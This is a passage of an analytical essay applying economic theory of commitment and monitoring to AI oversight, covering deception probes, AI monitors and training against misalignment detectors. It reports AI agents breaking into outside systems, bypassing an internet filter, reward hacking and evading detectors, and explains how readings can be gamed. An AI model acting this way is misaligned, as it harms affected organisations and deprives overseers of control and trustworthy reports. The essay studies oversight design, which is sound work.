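Commitment matters less when the overseer judges evidence that someone else supplies. In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015) consider an agent who can withhold verifiable evidence but cannot fake it, and who always wants the largest possible reward. The principal wants the reward to match what the agent deserves. Hart and colleagues prove that the principal does equally well whether it commits to a reward policy in advance or chooses the reward that seems best after seeing the evidence.

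In one example, a dean wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Without commitment, those with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence hide it, so the dean pays everyone who shows nothing the group's average value, which is 50. To get professors to reveal bad evidence, the dean would have to promise them more than those who show nothing would get. But professors with bad evidence are worth less, so the promise would move salaries further from what the dean wants to pay.

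The equivalent in AI oversight is a developer that chooses which inspection records to show a regulator. If the records are authentic and the developer always wants the most permissive decision, the regulator doesn't need to bind itself in advance. It can treat a missing reading as a bad sign when it decides. Hart and colleagues similarly take their result to imply that criminal courts should be free to draw adverse inferences when a defendant exercises the right to silence.

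The result depends on what the agent wants. In another of their examples, half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60. The other half have bad evidence, are worth 30, and want a salary as close as possible to 50 because a higher one brings duties they dislike. Without commitment, nobody shows any evidence, and the dean pays everyone 45. If the dean could commit to paying 35 for bad evidence and 65 for none, those with bad evidence would have no reason to hide it, and each salary would differ from what the professor is worth by 5 instead of 15. A developer negotiating over a release probably wants as much as it can get, but it is much less clear that a model's preferences would be this simple.

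Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extend the result to several agents, such as departments competing for one post. To explain it, they consider a group of agents who have all shown the same evidence. The principal would like to pick out those who are better than the group's average, but any who had evidence to set themselves apart would already have shown it. It would also like to pick out those who are worse, but they would come forward only if rewarded, which defeats the purpose. The proof also covers agents with opposite preferences, as long as those preferences differ only in direction.

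Two conditions limit how far these results apply to internal-state rules. First, the evidence must be impossible to forge, and a model whose readings show no misconduct while its misconduct continues supplies something close to forged evidence. Second, the evidence must already exist and require no resources from the principal. Ben-Porath and colleagues caution that not all of their results apply when the principal must spend resources to verify claims. An overseer that must spend resources on inspections may therefore still have to commit to inspecting, even if it can safely avoid committing to a particular response.

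### Limits that stay worth enforcing

A rule can also require an action that the overseer will still want to take when the time comes. Suppose again that a flagged model has a 15% probability of being deceptive and that releasing it is worth 100. Suppose also that a delay would reduce the payoff by 10 but reveal for certain whether the model is deceptive. Releasing immediately yields 100 minus 15% of the harm, while waiting yields about 75, since there is an 85% chance that the model is honest and can be released. Waiting is therefore better than immediate release if the harm exceeds about 167, whereas shelving the model outright is better only if the harm exceeds about 667. Between those figures, the overseer can credibly promise to pause and investigate, but not to shelve the model. This advantage disappears if the pause would reveal nothing.

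*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes a more general argument for limits of this kind. In its model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. People learn about the technology's dangers as its use spreads and as time passes. The firm suffers less of the harm than society does, or captures more of the gains, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. The regulator can tax the firm's choices or cap the scale at each date, but does not know exactly what the firm has learned or wants.

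Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best guarantee against the worst case comes from a cap that the regulator adjusts as it learns. At each date, the cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. The firm may go slower, and if it does because it expects bad news, the regulator is at least as well off. When there are finitely many possible scales, this cap is also the only time-consistent policy with the best guarantee. Other policies with the same guarantee include payments that vary below the cap, and the regulator would later want to change them.

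The cap suits a rule on internal states because the regulator can adjust it as inspection results come in. For example, the rule could limit a model to 10,000 users until a second inspection comes back clean, so the regulator would not have to make a final decision about the model after one flag. However, the theorem assumes a regulator that acts in society's interest, so a cap that a developer sets for itself would stay credible only at the looser level that suits the developer. The theorem also assumes an infinite penalty for exceeding the cap, so it covers the regulator's willingness to keep the limit but not its ability to enforce it.

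Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, reach a similar design when verification is expensive. Their agent knows more than the principal and leans towards taking too large an action. The best rule often lets the agent choose freely up to a threshold. If the threshold is restrictive enough, the agent can request an audit and then take the action the audit shows to be efficient. When audit costs are high, a principal who can commit may do better by auditing only intermediate actions. A principal who cannot commit to inefficient choices after an audit always does best with the threshold and the option to request an audit. Under such a rule, a developer could make a small release without inspection but would have to request an inspection before a general release. The overseer would never have to block a model it believed was safe just to keep its word.

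### Leaving some decisions open

Rigid rules have a weakness when they depend on what the model or the developer reports about itself. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) studies unverifiable reports from an agent whose preferences don't depend on the truth. If the principal fully commits to a response for each report, the agent loses nothing by sending reports unrelated to the truth. Full commitment therefore guarantees the principal no more than it could get without any reports. The principal can guarantee itself more by committing most of the time and keeping a small chance of deciding freely.

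Iakovlev's simplest example can be applied to a model that always wants wider deployment. Half the time, a fixed rule grants full deployment after the report "safe" and none after "unsafe". The other half of the time, a human reads the report and decides. Models will send both reports only if the two are equally attractive on average, so the human has to grant full deployment after "unsafe" and none after "safe". That decision makes sense only if safe models report "unsafe" and unsafe models report "safe", so the human can still tell from the report whether a model is safe.

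The gain can be modest. In an insurance example, partial commitment guarantees the insurer about 10% more than it would get with no information. Full commitment could deliver about 30% more, but only if the applicant cooperates. The guarantee also excludes the case where every agent sends the same report, which no rule in the model can prevent. More importantly, the discretion that helps in Iakovlev's result is a known, usually small chance that someone will interpret the report afresh. The result does not support a developer's freedom to waive a rule when the launch date is near, which is a very different kind of discretion.

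Checking reports against later outcomes does not remove the incentive to exaggerate. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that reports how confident it is that an action will succeed. The model earns a score for accuracy, but it also benefits when an overseer approves the action, which happens only if the reported confidence is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 90%, the score falls by the square of the error, and approval is worth 0.04 on the same scale. The model then gains by claiming 90% whenever its true chance of success is above 70%. This holds even though the overseer announced the approval rule in advance and keeps to it. An overseer that uses a model's own reports to decide where to inspect should expect the same kind of distortion and choose at least some of its inspections at random.

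### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic put a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A developer has the most to lose from pausing when a rival is close behind, so Anthropic withdrew the promise in the circumstances where it would have been hardest to keep. No finding about a particular model prompted the change. The narrower policy is more believable than the old one, but it protects the public in fewer situations.

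In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. That delay was a failure to inspect. OpenAI then responded to the attack with a two-week pause in the part of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares models for deployment, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

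METR later studied the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and concluded that they had mainly been trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. This analysis is the closest thing to internal evidence in the episode. METR published it on 26 August, eight days after OpenAI announced the pause, so it helped explain the attack but did not trigger the response.

In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) links this to a much wider pause covering training, evaluation and other tool use by the company's most capable models. The Associated Press instead links the pause to agents that probed US government websites over the summer. Both reports attribute the pause to the agents' behaviour. Anthropic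 also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, after disclosing that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

The decision closest to a release rule came at the end of September. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the scope it had been given. The company's internal tests measured the model's behavior, not its internals. Shelving the model was a real sacrifice, though a smaller one than it might have been, since OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market. OpenAI had classed that earlier model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework, and released it anyway with its strongest cyber capabilities restricted to a small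 group of testers. This restriction looks more like a cap than a refusal to release.

These cases are reasonable evidence that developers will pause after an incident that outsiders can see, or hold back a model that fails a behavioural test. They are much weaker evidence that developers would do either because of a probe reading. After the attack on Hugging Face, nobody had to argue about whether an attack had taken place, whereas a flag from the tool with 5% false alarms would leave an 85% chance that the model was honest. Most of the responses were also pauses, which are worthwhile at much lower levels of harm than shelving. The outside assessments that OpenAI announced in November may produce more evidence from models' reasoning, but a better test of an internal-state rule would be a costly delay triggered by a reading before the model had done anything wrong.

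## Deciding how much the overseer should see

An overseer that is willing to inspect a model and act on the result must still decide how closely to look. It could ask for a single score per model, or for the activations from every test conversation. How much it should see depends largely on whether it can commit to its rules in advance. Economists developed most of the theory to describe employers and their staff, but a few recent papers model AI systems directly.

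### The case for seeing more

The standard argument for more information comes from *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979). One of its examples is a repairman whose employer cannot see how hard he works, only how long the machine runs before it breaks down. Paying him by running time gives him a reason to work, but it also makes his income depend on luck, and he dislikes risk. The best contract balances motivating him against insuring him. In Holmstrom's numerical version, he works half as hard as he would if the employer could observe his effort.

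Suppose the machine can also break because of a part the repairman does not control, and the employer can find out which part failed. The employer can then pay him more for the same running time when that other part was at fault. Holmstrom proves more generally that a further signal allows a contract that makes both sides better off if and only if the signal is informative, meaning that it reveals something about effort that the outcome alone does not. If *x* is the outcome, *y* the signal and *a* the effort, the signal is uninformative when the joint probability of *x* and *y* given *a* can be written as *f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*, *a*). For any given outcome, each value of the signal is then equally likely whether the repairman worked hard or not, so the signal cannot help the employer judge his effort.

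A signal can be very noisy and still pass this test. Zhang and colleagues' probe missed most false claims at a strict threshold, but it would pass easily because a flag was about 19 times as likely after a false claim as after a true one. A contract can allow for the noise by attaching only a small reward or penalty to the reading. Holmstrom also points out that the signal remains informative if the employer saves money by checking it only after a bad outcome, or at random. An overseer could likewise keep its most expensive inspections for models that have had an incident.

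The theorem assumes that the signal costs nothing and that the contract can use it freely, whereas many oversight rules allow only a few responses. If a developer can only release a model or hold it back, a reading that raises the probability of deception from 5% to 8% may be informative without changing the decision. Holmstrom accepts that an informative signal may not help when the form of the contract is restricted. His proof also relies on the first-order approach, a mathematical shortcut that considers only small changes in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a condition that accounts for larger changes, so the argument for using informative signals does not depend on the shortcut.

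A more serious limitation for oversight is that the theorem assumes the employer always pays what it agreed to. Holmstrom notes in a footnote that employment contracts within firms rarely mention monitoring, and that firms keep their unwritten promises because they care about their reputation in the labour market. An overseer that deals with the same few developers every year might keep its word for a similar reason, but an overseer making a one-off decision about a very valuable model has much less to lose by breaking its word.

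### How a closer look can weaken a threat

Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, drops the assumption that the principal will stick to its original terms. He shows that making it easier to learn about an agent's performance can make the principal's threats less credible, which weakens the agent's incentives. A better-informed principal can see when renegotiating would benefit it, so its promise not to renegotiate is harder to believe. The following example applies his argument to AI, using invented numbers.

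A regulator has approved many AI systems and reviews each one after a year. Of these, 60% are good and 40% are bad, meaning they have a flaw that their developers cannot repair. A good system has a 10% chance of a serious failure during the year if its developer takes care, for instance by checking the logs every day, and a 50% chance otherwise. A bad system has a 90% chance either way. Taking care lowers the developer's payoff by 3, and losing approval lowers it by 10. Each developer knows whether its own system is good. At the review, a good system is worth 8 to the regulator, a bad one 0, and a replacement 5.

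Suppose first that the regulator sees only the failures. If the developers of good systems take care, 42 out of 100 systems fail, and only 6 of those 42 are good. Keeping a failed system is then worth about 1.1 on average, so the regulator replaces it. The developer of a good system expects this and takes care. Care costs it 3 but cuts its risk of failure by 40 percentage points, which saves it 4 on average. This depends on the developer knowing that its system is good. If it knew only that 60% of systems are good, it would expect care to save 2.4 and would not take care.

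Now suppose the regulator can look inside each system at the review and see which ones are good. When a good system has failed, the regulator would still rather keep it, because 8 is more than 5. Developers of good systems foresee this and stop taking care. The regulator chooses better among the systems, which raises their average value after the review from 6.42 to 6.80, but failures rise from 42 to 66 per 100 systems. Inspection therefore leaves the regulator worse off if its loss from each failure is more than 0.38 / 0.24, or about 1.6.

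A regulator that can commit avoids this loss. It can use inspection to replace all the bad systems, including those that happened not to fail. It can also still withdraw a good system that fails, so developers keep taking care.

| | Average value after review | Failures per 100 systems | Net value if a failure costs 1 | Net value if a failure costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 6.42 | 42 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
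| Inspection without commitment | 6.80 | 66 | 6.14 | 4.82 |
| Inspection with commitment | 6.62 | 42 | 6.20 | 5.36 |

To keep this commitment, the regulator must replace six good systems in every hundred, at a loss of 3 each, even though everyone can see that they are good. It could replace fewer by withdrawing a good system after only slightly more than 75% of failures, which is enough to make care worthwhile. If failures caused very little loss, it could also commit to keeping every good system. A regulator that can commit would never do worse than one that sees the same readings but cannot commit.

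The regulator's threat to replace failed systems can lose its credibility even when the inspection tool makes mistakes. Suppose the tool passes 95% of good systems and 5% of bad ones. The regulator would then keep every system that passed and replace every one that did not, whether or not it had failed, so taking care would not improve a developer's prospects. With a weaker tool that passes 80% of good systems and 20% of bad ones, the result depends on whether the regulator expects developers to take care. If it does, a failed system that passes inspection has only a 40% chance of being good, so the regulator replaces it and care is worthwhile. If it does not, failure is weaker evidence of a flaw, and the same system has a 77% chance of being good. The regulator then keeps it, and developers have no reason to take care. In this example, buying a better tool could make developers less careful.

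The timing of inspection also matters. If the regulator inspected the systems before approving them, it could replace the bad ones before they did damage. The good ones would still run without care, but failures among the original systems would fall to 30 per 100, from 42 without inspection. (The value of 5 for a replacement already allows for its own failures.) The loss in the example comes from inspecting late, when the reading mainly serves to excuse developers whose systems have failed.

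### Limiting how readings are used

An overseer may not have to give up information to keep its threats credible. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) distinguishes the evidence that monitoring can produce from the policy for processing, disclosing and acting on it. In Tian's model, the designer commits to a policy that can depend on everything that has happened so far. Even with better monitoring, full disclosure need not be the best policy, because how the designer uses information affects what an AI agent does when nobody observes its actions directly.

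In the regulator's case, a separate office could inspect the systems and send only a recommendation to keep or withdraw each one. Suppose the office recommends withdrawing every bad system and every good one that has failed. It then recommends withdrawing 46 out of 100 systems, of which 6 are good. The regulator cannot tell which 6 are good, even if it knows which systems failed, so it follows the recommendation. Developers of good systems keep taking care, and the regulator does as well as it would with full commitment.

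This works only if the office can resist pressure to say more. The regulator would gain by learning which six systems were good, and the developers of those systems would want it to know. The arrangement moves the need for commitment from the regulator to the office, which may be easier to bind because losing a good system does not hurt it. For an internal-state rule, inspectors could give the person who decides on release a pass or fail, without being allowed to discuss individual readings. But an outside reviewer would need access to the readings afterwards to check that the inspectors had applied the agreed threshold.

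Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, shows that restricting the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what it privately knows. Developers usually know things about their models that no probe will detect, so this is a possible benefit to weigh against the value of closer inspection.

### Harsh overseers and discouraged developers

A regulator that sees too much may be too forgiving, as in the example, or too harsh. Zhu (2019) studies a principal whose monitoring is private, so the agent has to rely on what the principal reports. With certain kinds of extra information, the principal would later demand a great deal of effort, which would be very inefficient. It would like to promise not to, but nobody could verify that it was reporting its private information as promised. The two sides therefore agree on a contract that limits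 the principal's power to punish. The agent then makes less effort, and the principal ends up worse off than with the poorer monitoring.

An overseer that keeps both its probe and its readings secret could face the same problem, because a developer that cannot tell a real flag from an invented one has good reason to insist on small penalties. Letting a third party repeat the measurement would address this more directly than having the overseer inspect less.

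Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole describe a different drawback of letting the overseer see more in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who knows little about the options usually accepts a subordinate's proposal, which gives the subordinate a reason to search for good ones. A better-informed manager overrules more proposals, so the subordinate puts less work into them. A manager may even benefit from having too many subordinates to supervise closely, because the overload acts as a commitment not to interfere.

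Suppose a developer's safety team is looking for a new safeguard and the overseer has the final say. When the overseer is informed, it imposes the safeguard it likes best, which is worth 100 to it. When it is uninformed, it accepts whatever the team has found, which is worth 90 to it, or gets nothing if the team has found nothing. Suppose also that the team adjusts its effort so that its chance of finding a safeguard equals the chance that the overseer will leave the choice to it. An overseer that is never informed then gets 90 on average. One that is informed half the time gets 50 from its own choices and 22.5 from the team's, or 72.5, and one that is always informed gets 100. So an overseer with a limited budget for expertise might do better to leave the design of safeguards to the developer than to intervene half the time.

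### Watching decisions or watching results

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, considers experts who want to look able. The principal benefits from seeing the results of an expert's decision. But if the principal also sees the decision itself, the expert may ignore useful evidence and do what an able expert would be expected to do.

In Prat's example, an expert has to say which of two equally likely situations, here called "danger" and "safe", is the real one. Half of all experts are good and half are bad, and they do not know which type they are. A good expert always recognizes danger, but when the situation is safe, a good expert's impression is no better than a coin toss. A bad expert's impression is no better than a coin toss in either situation. If the principal sees only whether the answer was right, experts do best by following their impressions, and they are right 5/8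 of the time.

If the principal also sees the answer, saying "safe" puts the expert's reputation at risk. An expert who says "safe" when there is danger must be a bad one, since a good expert would have recognized it. An expert who says "danger" and is right has a two-thirds chance of being good. When there is no danger, either answer leaves the chance that the expert is good at one half. Every expert therefore says "danger", whatever the evidence suggests, and is right only half the time. The principal also learns nothing about who is good, because all the experts give the same answer.

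Prat calls the quality of the agent's behaviour "discipline" and the principal's ability to tell good agents from bad "sorting". In the regulator example, inspection improved sorting and harmed discipline. In Prat's example, observing the decision harms both. But in versions of his model where neither impression suggests much more ability than the other, experts continue to follow the evidence, and observing their decisions improves sorting without harming discipline.

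The argument applies most directly to human inspectors. Suppose a regulator reads every provisional judgement that an evaluator's staff make about a model, long before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. Staff who hope for further contracts may raise the concerns that a competent inspector is expected to raise, even when their own analysis contradicts them. Prat finds that the more reliably the principal observes results, the more it can observe decisions without encouraging conformity. He reports that more than 30 countries have open-government codes, and all of them allow some secrecy while a decision is in progress. A regulator could wait to read inspectors' working notes until it has some evidence of whether the inspectors were right.

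It is less clear whether the argument applies to AI models. Information from a model's internals is closer to information about its decisions than about their results, but Prat's mechanism requires an agent that behaves differently to improve its reputation. Prat also assumes that the principal cannot sign a long-term contract that rewards good results. An overseer who could sign one would have another way to encourage honest judgement.

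A promise not to look is also hard to keep. Once the expert has acted, the principal always gains by seeing the decision, because it helps with sorting. This gain tends to be largest in the cases where the principal should have promised not to look. An overseer that decides to see less therefore needs to make that choice binding, for example by not collecting the information or by leaving it with someone else.

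### Whether an AI monitor should explain itself

An overseer that uses one AI to inspect another and recommend whether to stop a release must also decide whether to see the reasons for the recommendation. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a decision-maker, such as a radiologist, who disagrees with an AI. The AI may have noticed something she overlooked (an attention difference), or both may have seen the same evidence but interpreted it differently (a comprehension difference). Pointing out what she overlooked always persuades her, but a different interpretation persuades her only if her own judgement is sufficiently worse than the AI's.

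If the AI gives no reasons, the overseer has to guess which kind of disagreement she is facing. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of disagreements are attention differences, where the AI has spotted something she missed, and that the AI is right in 95% of these and 40% of the rest. If she sees the reasons, she follows the AI only in the attention differences. If she sees only the recommendation, she follows it every time, because the attention differences raise its overall chance of being right to 56.5%. She then also follows it in the other 70% of disagreements, where it is usually wrong.

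More persuasion does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In this example, the decision-maker is right in 70.5% of disagreements when she sees the AI's reasons and 56.5% when she does not. But Li and colleagues find that hiding the reasons can improve accuracy when decision-makers also worry about their reputations. When the reasons are visible, skilled people rely on their own interpretation, and less skilled people imitate them by rejecting the AI's advice even when it is right. Hiding the reasons makes skilled people more willing to follow the advice, so following it no longer suggests a lack of skill and less skilled people can accept good advice too. Li and colleagues also find that people who see no reasons may be more willing to gather further evidence.

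Hiding the monitor's reasons creates a problem for oversight that the model leaves out. Anyone who later reviews a decision to stop a release will want to know why the monitor recommended stopping it. Li and colleagues discuss another kind of secrecy that avoids this problem, in which nobody learns whether the decision-maker deferred to the AI. An overseer could let its inspectors consult the monitor and see its reasons privately, then judge the inspectors on the quality of their final decisions.

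### Uncertainty about a model's bias

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask how valuable it is to understand an AI that a human controls by setting limits. The paper, which they describe as preliminary, also covers models that deliberately underperform on capability tests, but its interpretability example assumes an AI that can take any action. This highly simplified example leads to the surprising result that a less predictable AI can be better to have.

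Suppose an AI decides what share of a budget to spend. The right share, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the AI knows it. The AI prefers to spend θ + *b*, where its bias *b* is never negative. The human's loss is the squared difference between the share the AI spends and θ. The human can only set a cap, *k*, so the AI spends θ + *b* or *k*, whichever is lower.

As long as *k* is at least as large as *b*, the average loss has two parts. When θ is below *k* − *b*, the cap does not bind and the loss is *b*², which contributes (*k* − *b*) × *b*². When θ is higher, the AI spends *k*, and averaging the squared error over that range contributes *b*³/3 + (1 − *k*)³/3. Together they give:

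Loss = *k* × *b*² − (2/3) × *b*³ + (1 − *k*)³/3

If the human is unsure of the bias, *b*² and *b*³ become averages over its possible values. Let *S* be the average of *b*² and *T* the average of *b*³. Raising the cap slightly changes the loss at the rate *S* − (1 − *k*)². The best cap makes this zero, and substituting it into the formula gives the lowest possible loss:

*k* = 1 − √*S*

Loss = *S* − (2/3) × *S*^(3/2) − (2/3) × *T*

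Bergemann and colleagues prove that no more elaborate menu of limits does better, provided that no possible bias exceeds this cap. In particular, the human gains nothing by asking the AI how biased it is. A more biased AI wants a looser cap, while the human would want to give it a tighter one, so the AI has no reason to answer honestly. Reading the AI's internals could help because it does not depend on the AI's answer.

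To find the effect of uncertainty, let *m* be the average bias and *v* its variance, so that *S* = *m*² + *v*. If the possible biases lie symmetrically around the average, *T* = *m*³ + 3*mv*. A small increase in the variance then changes the loss at this rate:

1 − √*S* − 2*m* = *k* − 2*m*

The human therefore benefits from less uncertainty when the cap is more than twice the average bias, and from more uncertainty when the cap is lower than that. Without a cap, the loss would be *m*² + *v*, so less uncertainty would always be better.

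Here is what the formulas give for an average bias of 0.35:

| The AI's bias | Best cap | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.0653 |
| 0.2 or 0.5 with equal odds, unreadable | 0.62 | 0.0639 |
| 0.2 or 0.5 with equal odds, read before the human sets the cap | 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.0563 |

The human does slightly worse with the AI whose bias is known than with the one whose bias might be 0.2 or 0.5. This agrees with the sign condition, since 0.65 − 0.70 is negative. It happens because the cap limits how much damage a high bias can do. With a bias of 0.5 and a cap of 0.5, the AI always spends half the budget, and the human loses 0.0833 on average, the same as by fixing the spending at half without any AI. With a bias of 0.2 and the best cap for that bias, the human loses only 0.0293. An even chance of a fairly useful AI or a useless one can therefore be better than an AI known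 to be in between.

For AIs that are well aligned on average, reducing uncertainty about the bias lowers the loss instead of raising it. A known bias of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.0087, while a bias equally likely to be 0 or 0.2 gives 0.0154. The formula implies that, within the range where it applies, less uncertainty always helps when the average bias is below about 0.29 and always hurts when it is above one third. Between those values, the effect depends on how much uncertainty there already is.

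Bergemann and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean how certain the human is about the bias a training method will produce, which is different from inspecting a particular model. The first two rows of the table compare different AIs, and no inspection could turn one into the other. The second and third rows are for the same AI and show that an accurate reading of its bias reduces the loss from 0.0639 to 0.0563. A reading that was correct 80% of the time would reduce the loss to 0.0612, a reduction about a third as large. The paper's result is therefore not a reason to avoid inspecting a model before setting its limits.

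Being able to cap the AI's freedom may be a reason to choose a different training method. In one of the paper's numerical examples, methods that produce a lower average bias also leave more uncertainty about it. A human who gave the AI complete freedom would choose a method with an average bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11. A human who could set the best cap would choose a method with an average bias of about 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20, accepting the extra uncertainty because the cap limits the worst cases. Better alignment and better understanding still reinforce each other, because a better-aligned AI gets more freedom and understanding the AI makes that freedom safer.

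All of this assumes that the human can commit to the cap and to leaving the AI's choices alone below it. Suppose the human knows that the bias is 0.35 and sees the AI spend 0.5. The human can work out that the right amount was 0.15 and will be tempted to take back the rest. An AI that expects this will overspend by more. Without commitment, but with the other assumptions unchanged, the human can learn nothing useful from the AI's spending once the bias is above 0.25. At a bias of 0.35, the loss rises from 0.0653 with commitment to 0.0833 without it. Knowing the bias lets the overseer correct the AI's choices, and an overseer who cannot resist doing so may lose much of the benefit of having an informed AI.

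### Conditions under which seeing more helps or hurts

The table assumes that inspection requires no resources and leaks no information. "Can hurt" means that the loss occurs under some conditions, not necessarily all.

| Situation | Effect of more information | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer can commit to how it uses readings | Helps, or does no harm | It can follow the same rule as before or a better one (Holmstrom) |
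| The rule allows only a few responses | May make no difference | The reading may be too weak to change the decision |
| The overseer inspects after a failure and cannot commit to a penalty | Can hurt | It forgives developers whose systems turn out to be good, so they take less care (Crémer) |
| The overseer inspects before approval and can replace bad systems | Helps in the regulator example | It removes bad systems before they fail |
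| Readings are private and the overseer cannot commit to restraint | Can hurt | The developer agrees only to weak penalties (Zhu) |
| The overseer can overrule proposals that the developer works to find | Can hurt, especially if the overseer is only partly informed | The developer searches less (Aghion and Tirole) |
| The overseer sees the results of experts' decisions | Helps | Experts have a reason to follow the evidence (Prat) |
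| The overseer also sees the decisions of experts who want to look able | Can hurt | Experts do what able experts are expected to do (Prat) |
| Inspectors see an AI monitor's reasons and worry about their reputations | Can hurt | They reject good advice in order to look skilled (Li and colleagues) |
| A committed overseer chooses between AIs with the same low average bias | Less uncertainty helps | The cap is more than twice the average bias (Bergemann and colleagues) |
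| A committed overseer chooses between AIs with the same high average bias | Less uncertainty hurts | The cap limits the damage from a high bias, while a low bias remains useful (Bergemann and colleagues) |
| A committed overseer reads an AI's actual bias before setting the cap | Helps | Each AI gets a cap that suits its bias |

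## Deciding whether inspection results may be used in training

An overseer can use inspection results to accept or reject a finished model. A developer can also use them to change the model, by rewarding clean results during training. But training a model against a deception detector may only teach it to pass the detector while remaining deceptive. A rule therefore has to state which uses of inspection results it allows.

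### How a test loses its meaning

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) illustrates the difference with the example of a developer who finds that only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. However, a small change to the weights would let a failing model pass without making it better aligned.

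Suppose the developer tests only finished models, discards any that fail and starts again with another idea. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalizes failure during training, the easiest way to avoid the penalty is a small change that lets a misaligned model pass without becoming aligned. Nearly all 100 models then pass, but still only 10 are aligned, so a model that passes has about a 10% chance of being aligned. The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is a guess about the path that training would take, as the post acknowledges.

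The post compares this to looking for someone who speaks French. If you stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If you first put up a poster offering a large cash prize for translating the sentence, people who speak no French will look up the translation.

Testing at the end doesn't help much if aligned models are very rare or the test is poor. According to the post, if 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Four tests of that quality would raise the chance to about 14% if their errors were independent.

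Training on a test can also be the better choice if it makes more models aligned. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, sets this out using Bayes' rule:

Odds that a passing model is aligned = (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models) × odds that any model is aligned

In the example, 10% of models are aligned, and aligned models pass the test at 9 times the rate of misaligned ones, so a model that passes has an even chance of being aligned. If training on the test makes every model pass, that ratio falls to 1, and the developer does better only if the training also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to more than half. According to the reply, such gains are possible if a model's values form early in training and then persist, because an early improvement could last. But the developer would need another test to find out whether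 this had happened.

### Repeated rounds of rejection

Discarding models that fail the test selects less strongly for models that fool it than training against the test does, but the effect grows with repeated attempts. With one attempt, the developer in the example has a 9% chance of releasing an aligned model, a 9% chance of releasing a misaligned one and an 82% chance of releasing nothing. If it keeps trying until a model passes, it is certain to release something, and the chance of releasing a misaligned model rises to 50%. A rule that rejects flagged models should therefore limit the number of attempts.

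The 50% figure also depends on the developer's ideas succeeding or failing independently. According to the reply, this is unrealistic because the same people usually came up with all of them, so each failure makes the others less likely to work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of the ideas work and a 50% chance that 20% of them do, for an average of 10%. A model that passes on the first attempt then has a 50% chance of being aligned, but one that passes after five failures has a 34% chance.

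Developers also learn which methods tend to pass. Suppose a developer has two training recipes, A and B, and each produces aligned models 10% of the time. Aligned models pass the test 90% of the time under either recipe. Misaligned models pass 10% of the time under A but 50% under B, because B's models are harder to read. The developer doesn't know this. It uses the recipes equally in the first round, then gives each one a share of the next round equal to its share of the models that passed.

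| Round | Share of models trained with B | Share of models that pass | Share of passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 36% | 25% |
| 2 | 75% | 45% | 20% |
| 3 | 90% | 50% | 18% |

The pass rate rises, but the share of aligned models stays at 10%. The developer never rewarded a model for passing, yet it has drifted towards the recipe that defeats the test. This does less damage than direct training because the share of passing models that are aligned never falls below about 17%, compared with 10% when every model learns to pass.

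The developer could not detect the problem from pass rates alone. If a third recipe made half its models aligned and left all of them as readable as A's, its pass rate would be 50%, slightly below B's 54%. But a model that passed would have a 90% chance of being aligned under this recipe, compared with 17% under B. To tell the two recipes apart, the developer would need a second test that had not been used to choose the recipes.

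### Experiments on training against detectors

The best-known evidence comes from an OpenAI study of the chain of thought, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), which thezvi quotes at length in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Baker and colleagues trained reasoning models on coding tasks, and the models often engaged in reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended work. A second model that read the chain of thought caught far more of this hacking than a monitor that saw only the actions. Baker and colleagues then added the chain-of-thought monitor's verdict to the reward, so that reasoning about a hack lowered the score. They kept a separate measure of hacking out of the training so they could check whether the models were still doing it.

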